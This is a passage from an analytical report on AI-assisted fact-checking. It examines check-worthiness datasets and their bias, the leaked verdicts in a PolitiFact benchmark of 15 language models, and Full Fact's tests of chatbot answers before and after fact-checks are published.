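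Students made up 91% of the 405 participants. About one sentence in ten was a hidden test that three experts had already labelled, and the researchers relied on the 101 participants who agreed with the experts most closely. Selecting participants this way removes careless work, but it can also remove people who honestly disagree with the experts about what matters.

ClaimBuster's developers avoided using fact-checkers' past choices as labels because those choices could reflect one organisation's selection bias. In 2018, the organisers of CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking software, did use such choices, asking competitors to "mimic the selection strategies" of FactCheck.org (Atanasova, Màrquez and colleagues, *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab*, 2018). They labelled a sentence as worth checking if FactCheck.org had challenged it, which was true of only 90 of the 4,064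 sentences in the training data. For the Arabic version, they hired translators to translate US debates and a speech by Donald Trump. A system trained on this data would learn what an American organisation considered worth checking in American politics, and then apply it to Arabic text.

*A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (Gencheva, Koychev and colleagues, 2019) used the choices of nine news and fact-checking outlets that had covered four debates in 2016. Of the 5,415 sentences, 880 were picked by at least one outlet, but 492 of these were picked by only one, and just one sentence was picked by all nine. Each outlet followed its own editorial line and did not try to be exhaustive.

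The three datasets contain different mixtures of debates and speeches, but the definition of check-worthiness probably explains much of the difference in how many sentences qualify:

| Dataset | What made a sentence check-worthy | Check-worthy sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster | Participants thought the public would want to know if it was true | 5,318 of 22,281 | 24% |
| Nine outlets | At least one outlet had examined it | 880 of 5,415 | 16% |
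| CheckThat! 2018 (English) | FactCheck.org had challenged it | 282 of 8,946 | 3% |

Past choices can directly shape a model's suggestions. One group of inputs in Gencheva and colleagues' system measured only how many words a sentence shared with earlier examples, including claims PolitiFact had checked. With these inputs alone, an average of four of the system's top five suggestions were sentences that at least one outlet had picked. The scoring also counted a suggestion as an error if no outlet had picked it, as with Hillary Clinton's statement that five million people had lost their homes. Gencheva and colleagues acknowledged that some of these errors would be good candidates for a fact-check.

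FactCheck.org's choices alone were much harder to predict. The official score at CheckThat! 2018 ranged from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that every sentence FactCheck.org had chosen was ranked above all the others. The winning English entry scored 0.13, while a random order scored 0.05. Systems of that period could therefore copy only a small part of the organisation's selection pattern.

Labels taken from published fact-checks have another weakness. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes that fact-checkers do not publish every investigation. If a fact-checker investigates a claim, finds it accurate and drops it, a model trained on the published record will learn that the claim was not worth checking.

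Positive-unlabelled learning treats the sentences nobody chose to check as undecided, so the model can learn that some of them were worth checking too. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports "stark differences" in how annotators judge check-worthiness, and finds that this technique beat the best earlier results in two of three domains. The technique can recover overlooked claims that resemble the chosen ones, but is unlikely to find a subject that fact-checkers have never covered.

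### Who benefits from the ranking

The main study of who benefits from these models, Neumann and Wolczynski's *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?* (2023), is a simulation of Twitter built on a real network of followers. It uses three clusters of accounts: a majority with about 75% of the users, a minority community and a small community of experts.

The simulated users discuss two topics, one more important to the majority and the other to the minority. For example, the majority might be US citizens interested in collective bargaining and the minority immigrant workers interested in work permits. Neither community knows much about either topic. Each user has a score from 0 to 1 for how mistaken their beliefs are about each topic. The score rises when they read misinformation and falls when they read accurate information, and it changes more if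 the topic matters to them. Neumann and Wolczynski tuned the simulation so that false claims generally spread further than true ones, as earlier research had found on Twitter.

Halfway through, a check-worthiness model trained on the first half begins sending claims to fact-checkers. If one of these claims is false, it disappears from the network. The model ranks claims by multiplying two predictions: how many labellers would call the claim check-worthy, and how many users each post about it will reach.

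Neumann and Wolczynski varied three parts of this process. They trained the model either on the most viral claims overall or on equal numbers of viral claims from each community. The labels came from random users, from equal numbers of users in each community, or from the community that knew most about the topic. Fact-checkers then took the highest-scoring claims, either overall or in equal numbers from each topic.

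To measure the benefit, they calculated how much each user's mistaken beliefs changed in the second half, giving more weight to topics that mattered to that user, and compared this with the same simulated world without fact-checking. In the table, a larger benefit means a greater reduction in mistaken belief, and the ratio is the majority's benefit divided by the minority's.

| Part of the process | Option | Majority's benefit | Minority's benefit | Ratio |
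|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training claims | Most viral overall | 0.024 | 0.018 | 1.33 |
| | Equal numbers from each community | 0.041 | 0.022 | 1.86 |
| Labels | Random users | 0.017 | 0.010 | 1.70 |
| | Equal numbers from each community | 0.031 | 0.017 | 1.82 |
| | Most knowledgeable community | 0.048 | 0.032 | 1.50 |
| Claims checked | Top scores overall | 0.035 | 0.018 | 1.94 |
| | Top scores within each topic | 0.029 | 0.022 | 1.32 |

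Every option helped both communities, but the majority always gained more, probably because the ranking still rewarded reach, and a topic that matters to a large community reaches more people. Drawing training claims equally from each community widened the gap, since it helped the minority slightly and the majority a lot.

Choosing the top claims within each topic reduced the inequality most. The minority's benefit rose by 0.004 and the majority's fell by 0.006. However, the average benefit across the whole network fell from 0.030 to 0.025.

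The results on who should label the claims are harder to trust. According to the published formula, well-informed users are more likely to flag true claims as check-worthy and less likely to flag false ones. A model trained on their labels should therefore be worse at finding misinformation, but it performed best. Either the formula contains an error or something else produced the result.

The simulation makes it plausible that balanced training data can leave a gap between communities, and that a quota for each topic can narrow it. It cannot show how large the gap is on any real platform, and Neumann and Wolczynski offer their numbers only as a way to rank the options. The results depend on their assumptions that the two communities care about different topics, that software can sort claims by topic without error, and that a fact-check removes a false claim completely. The "minority" is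 a smaller cluster of accounts that an algorithm found in the follower network, so it does not represent any particular ethnic or social group.

The simulation also leaves out human editors. Its labels come from ordinary users, so the gap between communities does not come from fact-checkers' past choices. Its baseline is no fact-checking, so its results don't show whether software spreads the benefits more or less evenly than editors working without software.

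### Language models as judges

Developers using a large language model can put written criteria in the prompt instead of training it on examples. *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2024) tested this approach on five datasets and notes that criteria in a prompt can be changed without relabelling data. The model then follows an organisation's stated rules and relies less on the organisation's past choices, though its own training still influences how it interprets a word such as "harmful".

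Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026), in *MultiCW*, compared small trained models with large language models given only instructions, using a dataset of 123,722 texts in 16 languages. The small models, trained on this dataset, reached 92% accuracy, while the best of the 15 large models reached 79%. The large models were older ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and changing the prompt raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 65% to 73%.

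The trained models' advantage partly reflects how the researchers built the dataset. They counted material from fact-checking articles as check-worthy "by definition", and most of the dataset concerns health or politics, the subjects fact-checkers cover most. In the half written in formal language, they used sentences from Wikipedia as the examples not worth checking. A model can learn to tell Wikipedia sentences from fact-checking material without learning much about importance, which may be why the best trained models reached 97% on formal text but only about 87% on informal posts.

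Accuracy also varied by language. The trained models scored 96% to 98% in Portuguese, French and German but only 80% to 81% in Arabic, and the large language models struggled with both Arabic and Bulgarian. Machine translation may explain part of the gap. The sources had no informal Portuguese, French or German texts labelled as not worth checking, so Hyben and colleagues translated English ones by machine, and a model could do well in those languages partly by recognising translated text. Arabic and Bulgarian had original examples. A shortage of Arabic fact-checks is an unlikely cause, because Arabic was one of the best-supplied languages in the source data and the researchers then gave every language a similar number of examples.

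*Performance unfairness of large language models in cross-language fact-checking* (2026), a study of 4,500 claims in nine languages, also found that models did better in languages with more digital resources. Additional training narrowed the differences, especially in check-worthiness scoring.

Groups of people can also disagree about which claims are harmful. In *Diverse, but Divisive*, Neumann, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 how likely each of 160 fact-checked claims was to harm some demographic groups more than others. When they told it to answer as a man or as a woman, it exaggerated the differences between real men's and women's answers. When they didn't mention gender, its ratings were closer to men's, particularly on divisive topics. The human ratings came from only 27 American crowd workers, and GPT-3.5 is outdated, so current models may not share this bias. But if many newsrooms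 use the same model, any bias it has will affect all their lists.

Adding human reviewers helps only to the extent that they differ from one another. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) used language models to help label check-worthiness in hate speech. Two people worked with the model and four labelled without it, and all the annotators were researchers based in Europe.

### Does scanning more material widen coverage?

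The best argument for these tools is that staff working without them can go through only "a tiny fraction" of public material, according to Full Fact. Software that scans far more could find important claims in places no editor would have looked, even if it ranks them imperfectly.

Users of Full Fact's system choose which news sites, broadcasts, podcasts and social media pages to monitor. A classifier trained on Full Fact's own labelled data then identifies types of claim and removes those that nobody can check, such as predictions. This cuts hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands.

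In May 2025 Full Fact introduced a newer ranking system based on generative AI, according to the newsletter News Machines. It uses keyword lists to find subjects such as energy or asylum, then scores each claim on criteria such as whether it is specific and whether it affects many people or just one. Staff see the top claims listed by topic, which resembles the arrangement that reduced inequality in Neumann and Wolczynski's simulation. However, the system leaves out any subject missing from the keyword lists, and its preference for claims that affect many people could work against small communities.

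There are some signs of wider coverage. The software alerted a fact-checker to a misreported study of prostate cancer screening, and the study's author and a newspaper issued corrections. After Full Fact introduced its tools to 25 Arabic-speaking organisations, many began monitoring events live for the first time, and they have published more than 200 fact-checks of claims found with the tools. The International Fact-Checking Network reported that Full Fact also offered the software to American newsrooms before the 2026 midterm elections.

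These examples show that the software finds claims people might have missed, but not that the resulting fact-checks cover a broader range of topics or communities. The 200 fact-checks could all concern subjects those organisations already covered. Neumann, Lee and colleagues cite a report that another tool, ClaimHunter, made claim selection 70% to 80% more efficient at one organisation, but this may mean only that staff found the same sorts of claims sooner.

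Staff time also limits what wider scanning can achieve. Full Fact published only about two fact-checks or related pieces a day in 2025. Scanning ten times as much material would not by itself raise that number, but the ranking would matter more because journalists could review only a smaller share of the scanned claims. If developers then retrain the model on the claims journalists picked from its list, the tendencies in its early rankings could become stronger.

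A newsroom could find out whether its coverage has widened by recording the topics and speakers of all the claims its software scans, suggests and passes on for checking, and by comparing its fact-checks from before and after it adopted the tool. Staff could also review a small random sample of low-scoring claims to see what the ranking misses. An AI verifier has more capacity for such sampling than a newsroom.

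## Fifteen models tested on the PolitiFact archive

An AI verifier needs evidence about the claim it is checking, and the most convenient kind is an existing fact-check of the same claim. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, measured how much such fact-checks help. They asked 15 language models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to predict PolitiFact's verdicts from memory, with web search, or with summaries of PolitiFact's articles. Scores were far higher with the summaries, but each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the models could often copy the answer they were supposed to predict.

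### How the test worked

DeVerna and colleagues downloaded PolitiFact's archive from its launch in 2007 to October 2024 and kept 24,611 claims, which come disproportionately from famous politicians. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, summarise PolitiFact's article on each claim in a paragraph, and added PolitiFact's verdict in brackets at the end. Two people compared 100 summaries with the original articles. One judged them all faithful, and the other found minor inaccuracies in three.

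The researchers stored the summaries in a database searchable by meaning. For each test claim, a program searched the database using the speaker's name and the claim, and retrieved the three, six or nine closest summaries. The model received these with the claim and an instruction to use the most relevant ones. In the memory condition, it received only the claim and the speaker's name. Four of the models could also search the web, with or without the summaries.

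Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "Not enough information". The main comparison used 6,137 claims, about a quarter of the archive, spread over all the years it covers.

The researchers scored the answers by macro F1. For each rating, precision is the share of the model's uses of that rating that agree with PolitiFact, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model matches. F1 combines the two:

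F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings. An abstention lowers recall but not precision. A near miss, such as answering False when PolitiFact said Mostly False, counts as a full error. A program that picked ratings at random would score about 0.16 on these claims.

### Scores with and without the summaries

The table shows macro F1 for some of the models. Models that received summaries got six per claim. OpenAI's search models are separate versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A dash means the researchers did not test that combination.

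| Model | Memory | Web search | Summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
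| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |

Answering from memory, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, did slightly worse than random guessing because it called roughly 70% of claims Mostly False. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, scored only 0.06 higher on average than comparable standard models, and Google's scored 0.03 lower.

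The low scores partly reflect how fine the rating scale is. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama models on 17,856 PolitiFact claims by public figures. Without any evidence, the best model scored 0.31 when choosing among five ratings, but 0.72 when the researchers merged these into two. Random guessing would have scored about 0.2 and 0.5. The model could therefore often pick the correct broad category even when it missed the exact rating.

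These results also bear on whether models inherit verdicts from training. Most of PolitiFact's articles had been online for years when developers trained the models that DeVerna and colleagues tested, yet the models could rarely reproduce the exact ratings. They may still have learned the general outcome of many fact-checks. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) tests for this kind of evidence leakage by hiding the names in claims.

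Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but slightly lowered the scores of both Gemini models. The summaries raised every model's score, and all but the two smaller Llama models reached at least 0.80.

DeVerna and colleagues report an average gain of 233% from the summaries. The figure is large mainly because most models started with very low scores. A Llama model had the largest relative gain, 351%, but reached a score of only 0.66. GPT-4o's search version gained only 21% because it started at 0.76, and its final score of 0.92 was the highest in the study.

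### What the gain measures

For 96% of test claims, the database search returned the summary of PolitiFact's own fact-check of the claim among the top three results, and for 98% it was among the top six. So in nearly every case the model was given the correct answer, labelled as PolitiFact's verdict. To score well, it had to identify which summary dealt with the claim and repeat the verdict.

This task is claim matching, and the other summaries make it harder because they also include verdicts. Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.38 with six summaries. But a model can match claims without weighing any evidence, so the scores are a poor measure of how well it would judge a claim that PolitiFact had never examined.

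Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, ran a similar test and interpreted it more modestly. They gave models a claim and the article that checked it, including the verdict, and the best model reached an F1 of about 0.9 on false claims. They presented this as a test of whether models could extract information from a text, and as a check on their own grouping of fact-checkers' ratings. In a separate test of fact-checking itself, they limited Google results to pages that predated the claim and concluded that outside information did not significantly improve the models' performance.

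Sahitaj and colleagues also tried to keep fact-checks out of their search results by excluding well-known US fact-checking sites and any result whose preview text contained words such as "PolitiFact" or "debunk". With the remaining evidence, scores on the five-rating scale rose by only 0.02 to 0.04. Llama 3.2 3B was tested in both studies, and its score rose by 0.04 with this filtered search and by 0.24 with six PolitiFact summaries.

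The two gains are not strictly comparable, because Sahitaj and colleagues supplied short previews of web pages, while DeVerna and colleagues supplied whole paragraphs condensing a reporter's research. The filter may also have removed useful news articles that happened to mention a fact-check. Even so, the contrast suggests that most of the improvement came from having the fact-check itself.

The web search scores have the same problem. GPT-4o's search version linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers, and may have read the article in other cases without citing it. Some of the 0.50 gain must come from finding PolitiFact's verdict. To learn how much, the researchers could score the answers that link to the article separately from those that don't, or rerun the test with fact-checking sites blocked.

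The study provides a little evidence of how models respond when the archive has no answer. When models were given six summaries, the matching one was missing for about 2% of claims, or roughly 120. Models were instructed to answer "Not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant, but they often gave a verdict anyway. Some of these verdicts may have been reasonable, since a fact-check of a related claim can contain useful evidence. Still, a verifier that rarely reports when the archive lacks an answer could mislead people most on the subjects fact-checkers have neglected.

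Adding the archive could also widen the gap between well-covered and poorly covered groups of claims. GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's rating on 27% of claims from memory and on 86% with six summaries. Suppose again that fact-checkers have covered 60% of one group's claims and 10% of another's, and that GPT-4o does no better than from memory when there is no fact-check. Its accuracy would be

0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.27 ≈ 0.62

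for the first group and

0.1 × 0.86 + 0.9 × 0.27 ≈ 0.33

for the second. Both groups would be better off than with memory alone, but a gap of about 0.30 would open between them where there had been none.

The scoring is circular in another way. DeVerna and colleagues counted an answer as right when it agreed with PolitiFact, so a model that copied every PolitiFact verdict would score 1.0 even if some were wrong or politically slanted. A verifier that used a different archive could lose points without being any less accurate. Lee and colleagues found, for example, that Snopes and PolitiFact often label the same claim differently without truly contradicting each other.

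Researchers could avoid the first kind of circularity by deleting only the matching summary from the database for each test claim. This would show whether some 24,000 other fact-checks help a model judge a new claim. Removing only the verdicts would be a weaker test. It would show whether the model can reason from evidence to a rating, but a fact-checker would still have collected that evidence.

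### The case for curated archives

DeVerna and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the results. They argue that language models are limited by "whether they have access to the right information in the first place", not by their reasoning. They recommend that developers build carefully curated databases and design web search to prioritize good fact-checks.

The case for using a database of fact-checks is strong when fact-checkers have already examined the claim. Politicians often repeat themselves, so a verifier that reliably finds the earlier article can answer at once. GPT-4o scored 0.90 with the summaries but only 0.76 with web search alone, even though PolitiFact's articles are free online. A database therefore seems a more dependable way to deliver a fact-check than an ordinary search.

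It is less clear how dependable the program would be in daily use. It searched using PolitiFact's own wording of each claim and the speaker's name. It would probably find the matching article less often for a user who paraphrases a half-remembered post, because the search would have less information to match.

The conclusion about reasoning does not follow, because the models did not have to reason from the evidence to the rating. Later work also suggests that access to information is not enough. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on facts that can change, such as sports results and company revenues, and inserted a page with the correct answer into the search results. Search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points, but models often failed to use what they had found. When open models answered sports questions from search previews, 20% of their answers were out of date, compared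 with 1 in 48 when they opened a page and cited it.

DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that a full-scale archive would have to cover many subjects, stay up to date and deal with conflicting evidence. Covering many subjects is the hardest of these for an AI verifier meant to check more claims than people can, because someone must write the fact-checks before the archive can include them.

### What the search models cited

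Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers when it had web search but no summaries, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking never included one. DeVerna and colleagues think search failed to help these models because they had trouble finding useful sources.

The GPT models cited far more:

| Model | Summaries supplied? | Answers with any link | Answers linking to the matching PolitiFact article |
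|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini Search | No | 63% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini Search | Yes | 59% | 45% |
| GPT-4o Search | No | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-4o Search | Yes | 72% | 59% |

Even without the summaries, about 70% of the answers that contained a link cited the article whose verdict the model was trying to predict. Fact-checking sites were cited more than news outlets or government sites. PolitiFact was cited most, and FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN also ranked high. A general-purpose search model therefore relied heavily on fact-checkers for claims that PolitiFact has checked, without any special database.

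The researchers assessed the cited sites using reliability ratings from the company NewsGuard and a political lean score that runs from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary of the study, reports that nearly 99% of the sources were rated generally credible. The sources also leaned left overall. The most common combination of scores was PolitiFact's own, a perfect reliability score and a lean of −0.3, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded PolitiFact.

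DeVerna and colleagues offer two explanations. The model or its search system may favour left-leaning sources, or the lean may come from the information available, for example if more accurate sites tend to have left-leaning audiences. Their data are not enough to distinguish between the two.

Fact-checkers' choices could also contribute to the effect. Every test claim came from PolitiFact, so a search for it was likely to turn up fact-checking sites. If readers of Snopes and FactCheck.org lean left as PolitiFact's do, removing PolitiFact alone would leave much of the effect. Removing all fact-checkers from the count, or asking the models about claims nobody has checked, would test this.

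The measure describes who shared a site between 2011 and 2022, not what the site published. A left-leaning audience for the model's sources therefore does not show that the articles were slanted or that the model's verdicts favoured one party.

### Later tests of newer models

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 are now several generations old, and some of the results are out of date. Google's models no longer fail to cite sources. In *CommunityFact* (2026), a test in five languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash included at least one web link in 99% of its answers, compared with 53% for the small GPT-5-nano. But *SourceBench* (2026) rated the quality of Gemini 2.5 Flash's sources among the lowest of the systems it tested, and that of GPT-5's sources the highest.

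Newer models also answer more factual questions correctly without searching. In a Google benchmark described in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on factual questions from memory and 84% on tasks with web search. GPT-5 scored 56% and 78%. The two parts used different tasks, so the gap between a model's two scores only roughly indicates how much search helps.

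PolitiFact's verdicts remain difficult to predict. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to score how misleading PolitiFact claims were, from 0 to 1. The model reached a macro F1 of 0.70 at separating true from false claims, a much easier task than choosing among six ratings. It scored true claims too high, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.91 for false ones. The full-sized GPT-5.4 classified the claims only slightly better, although its average scores were further apart, at 0.37 for true claims and 0.90 for false ones.

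Part of the difficulty is that models use rating scales differently. Digital Today reported that a study by the company Lenz found 67% disagreement among five newer models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 often chose middle ratings such as "mostly true", while Gemini 3 Pro tended to choose "true" or "false". A model with either tendency would lose points on PolitiFact's six-point scale even if it understood the claims.

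Newer chatbots with search can do well on claims that already have a fact-check. *Althea* (2026) includes a small comparison in which ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave the correct verdict on all ten claims, Google's AI Mode on nine and Perplexity on eight. The tools could again reach the existing fact-checks, and one of them reported Snopes's rating for a rumour about a house the Obamas had rented. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a larger test by NPR and NewsGuard, in which popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. However, Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had written about them.

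The best evidence on how newer models perform without a fact-check comes from very recent news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about stories the BBC had published the same day. The best chatbots answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but did 11% to 13% worse when they had to answer in their own words. Few fact-checks can have existed for events only hours old, so the chatbots must have relied mainly on news reports. If they did as well on disputed political claims, the gap would be much smaller than the 0.30 calculated for GPT-4o. But the BBC had already published the answer to every question, and for many unchecked political claims no reliable outlet has published an answer.

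## Chatbot answers before and after a fact-check is published

PolitiFact had published most of its fact-checks years before researchers tested language models on them, so the tests could not show how models would have judged the claims before the fact-checks appeared. Full Fact has come closest to testing this. In February 2026, its staff began asking chatbots about claims just before publishing fact-checks of them, then asking again afterwards.

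Full Fact's reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim, of the kind a reader might ask. They put it to ChatGPT, three versions of Google's Gemini, and Grok, which also answers users publicly on X. They used each company's API, which lets other programs query a model, rather than the apps and websites most people use.

### Which errors disappeared

In the first five months, Full Fact listed 39 major errors, 33 from before the relevant fact-check was published and 6 from after. Many entries cover more than one model. For example, three of the five models described an AI-generated picture of a cabin window as a real photograph from a Ryanair flight on which a passenger was nearly sucked out. If each model is counted separately, the list contains 60 wrong answers from before publication and 7 from after.

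| Model | Wrong before publication | Same error afterwards | New error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 23 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 | 0 |

All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right once the fact-check was online. The two models that had mistaken a Green Party candidate's Bengali-language campaign video for an election victory celebration also corrected their answers after a fact-check was published. Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected their answers about a fake image of burning ambulances and an invented confrontation in the House of Commons.

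Other errors remained after the fact-checks were published. Grok used Full Fact's article to correct its answer about an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still described the image as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro said both before and after the fact-check that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then incorrectly said that he was not the mayor of New York.

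Of the 33 claims that drew errors before publication, 27 concerned a picture or video. A chatbot can compare a supposed government announcement with news reports, but an obscure clip may have no written coverage until a fact-checker traces it. Chatbots are therefore especially likely to depend on fact-checkers for claims about pictures and videos.

Some of the wrong answers suggest that the models had not seen the image. When Full Fact asked about a fake picture of a political rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT as "the East Lancs car boot sale". OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files. It also said that testing through the API did not reproduce the typical ChatGPT experience.

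Google made a similar complaint about the API and said that the Gemini models were out of date. The two oldest models made 21 of Gemini's 28 pre-publication errors, which partly supports the objection. Google also reported that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, the site "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact contacted it about the errors, when fact-checks were already online, so the results do not show how the website would have answered before publication.

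### How much of the improvement came from the fact-checks

Assuming Full Fact repeated every question and listed every remaining error, 54 of the 60 wrong answers disappeared after publication. Its articles probably caused some of these corrections, since the chatbots cited them. The list does not show how many would have happened anyway.

Full Fact also doesn't give the total number of questions, so its results cannot show how often chatbots were right without a fact-check. At its 2025 rate, it would publish about 310 fact-checks and related pieces in five months. If staff had asked about all of them, at least one model would have made a major error on about a tenth of the claims, compared with two thirds if they had asked about only 50.

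Chatbots can also change their answers by chance. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked four chatbots the same 13 questions about Russian disinformation repeatedly on a single day. On average, two answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash to the same question differed 17% of the time on whether to support the false claim, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots. Anyone who repeats only the questions that a chatbot got wrong will therefore see some improvement even when no new evidence has appeared.

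Other people may also publish relevant evidence between the two rounds. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says that anyone who repeats its chatbot audits weeks later will probably get different results, partly because of new debunks, other reliable reporting and updates to the models. Any of these could have improved the second round of answers in Full Fact's trial.

A comparison group would deal with most of these problems. It would consist of similar claims that nobody had fact-checked, and researchers would ask about them at the same two times:

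effect of fact-checks = change in accuracy on checked claims − change in accuracy on unchecked claims

Suppose chatbots' accuracy rises from 70% to 95% on checked claims and from 70% to 85% on unchecked ones. The fact-checks would then account for 10 of the 25 percentage points. Full Fact could create a comparison group by delaying a few randomly chosen finished articles for several days. This would leave some false claims unanswered for longer, which may be why fact-checkers have not tried it. Benchmarks that hide evidence published after a claim avoid the delay but do not test a live chatbot.

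### The same questions every day

Full Fact has since begun a separate benchmark that shows how answers vary over time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its team asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some questions were simple and factual, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and what Full Fact calls civic responsibility, which includes giving balanced information on democratic questions.

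Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and one model's answer became incoherent.

Several chatbots also made mistakes about rules that differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, giving one answer for the whole UK without the necessary exceptions. They probably gave the English rule most often, because most British people and news outlets are in England. If so, they would mislead people in the other three nations most often.

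This pattern resembles an inherited selection bias, but the chatbots could have learned it from British writing in general rather than from fact-checks. Finding a fact-check would not necessarily help, because an accurate article about the rules in England is poor evidence about the rules in Wales.

### Fabrications with and without a fact-check

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* covers 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications, including some that nobody had checked. The fabrications came from eight influence operations, which are organised campaigns to spread propaganda. The models rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked and 76% of the others.

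If fact-checkers had covered 60% of one group of claims and 10% of another, this 17-percentage-point difference would produce an accuracy gap between the groups of 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.085, compared with about 0.30 for GPT-4o on PolitiFact claims. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but rejecting an outright fabrication seems to depend much less on a fact-check than matching PolitiFact's six ratings does.

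Even 17 points may overstate what the fact-checks contributed, because journalists and officials are more likely to have responded to the prominent claims that fact-checkers prefer. The overall rejection rate of 81% implies that only about three in ten of the fabrications had a fact-check, and these may have been the best known.

When they had no fact-check, the models hedged much more often than they repeated the falsehood. They repeated disinformation in only 3% of all answers, so even if all of these concerned unchecked fabrications, the rate for that group would be about 4%. Roughly another 20% of answers on unchecked fabrications must have left the user unsure. Hedging counts as a failure in this test, but it can be the right response when a model has found no good evidence. The test also used only false claims, so a model that rejected anything unfamiliar would have scored perfectly.

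An exploratory part of the analysis suggests that the fact-checks worked partly through training. Models used the particular vocabulary of published corrections that had appeared early enough to be in their training data. DeVerna and colleagues found that models could rarely reproduce PolitiFact's exact ratings, but a model can retain the information that a story was fabricated without retaining its exact rating.

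### New theories and obscure claims

In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) examined whether chatbots respond differently to new conspiracy theories than to old ones, since they expected that fact-checkers would have had less time to address the new ones. In late 2024, they posed as a casually curious user and asked seven chatbots about nine theories. Five were at least 15 years old and thoroughly debunked, including the claims that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job and that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. Four were recent, including the claims that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton and that Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election.

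A conspiracy theory's age was a poor predictor of how consistently the chatbots countered it with facts and reliable sources. They countered the Hurricane Milton theory about as consistently as the 9/11 and Obama theories, although the hurricane had happened only weeks earlier. They did so less often for the claims that Trump had rigged the election or staged the attempt on his life. But they were most equivocal about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which people have investigated and argued about for six decades.

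FitzGerald and colleagues think the companies' safety rules explain much of the variation. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for instance, gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, mostly about politics. The age of a theory is also only a rough measure of its coverage, because a famous new claim can attract several fact-checks within days. The chatbots are now obsolete, so the study mainly shows that new claims were not always harder, even for early models.

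A claim's obscurity seems to matter more than its age. In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 about claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin. Three questions concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked. Five closely followed Pravda stories with names, places and figures too specific for anyone to have publicly debunked them. Another five, also very specific, came from a NewsGuard report.

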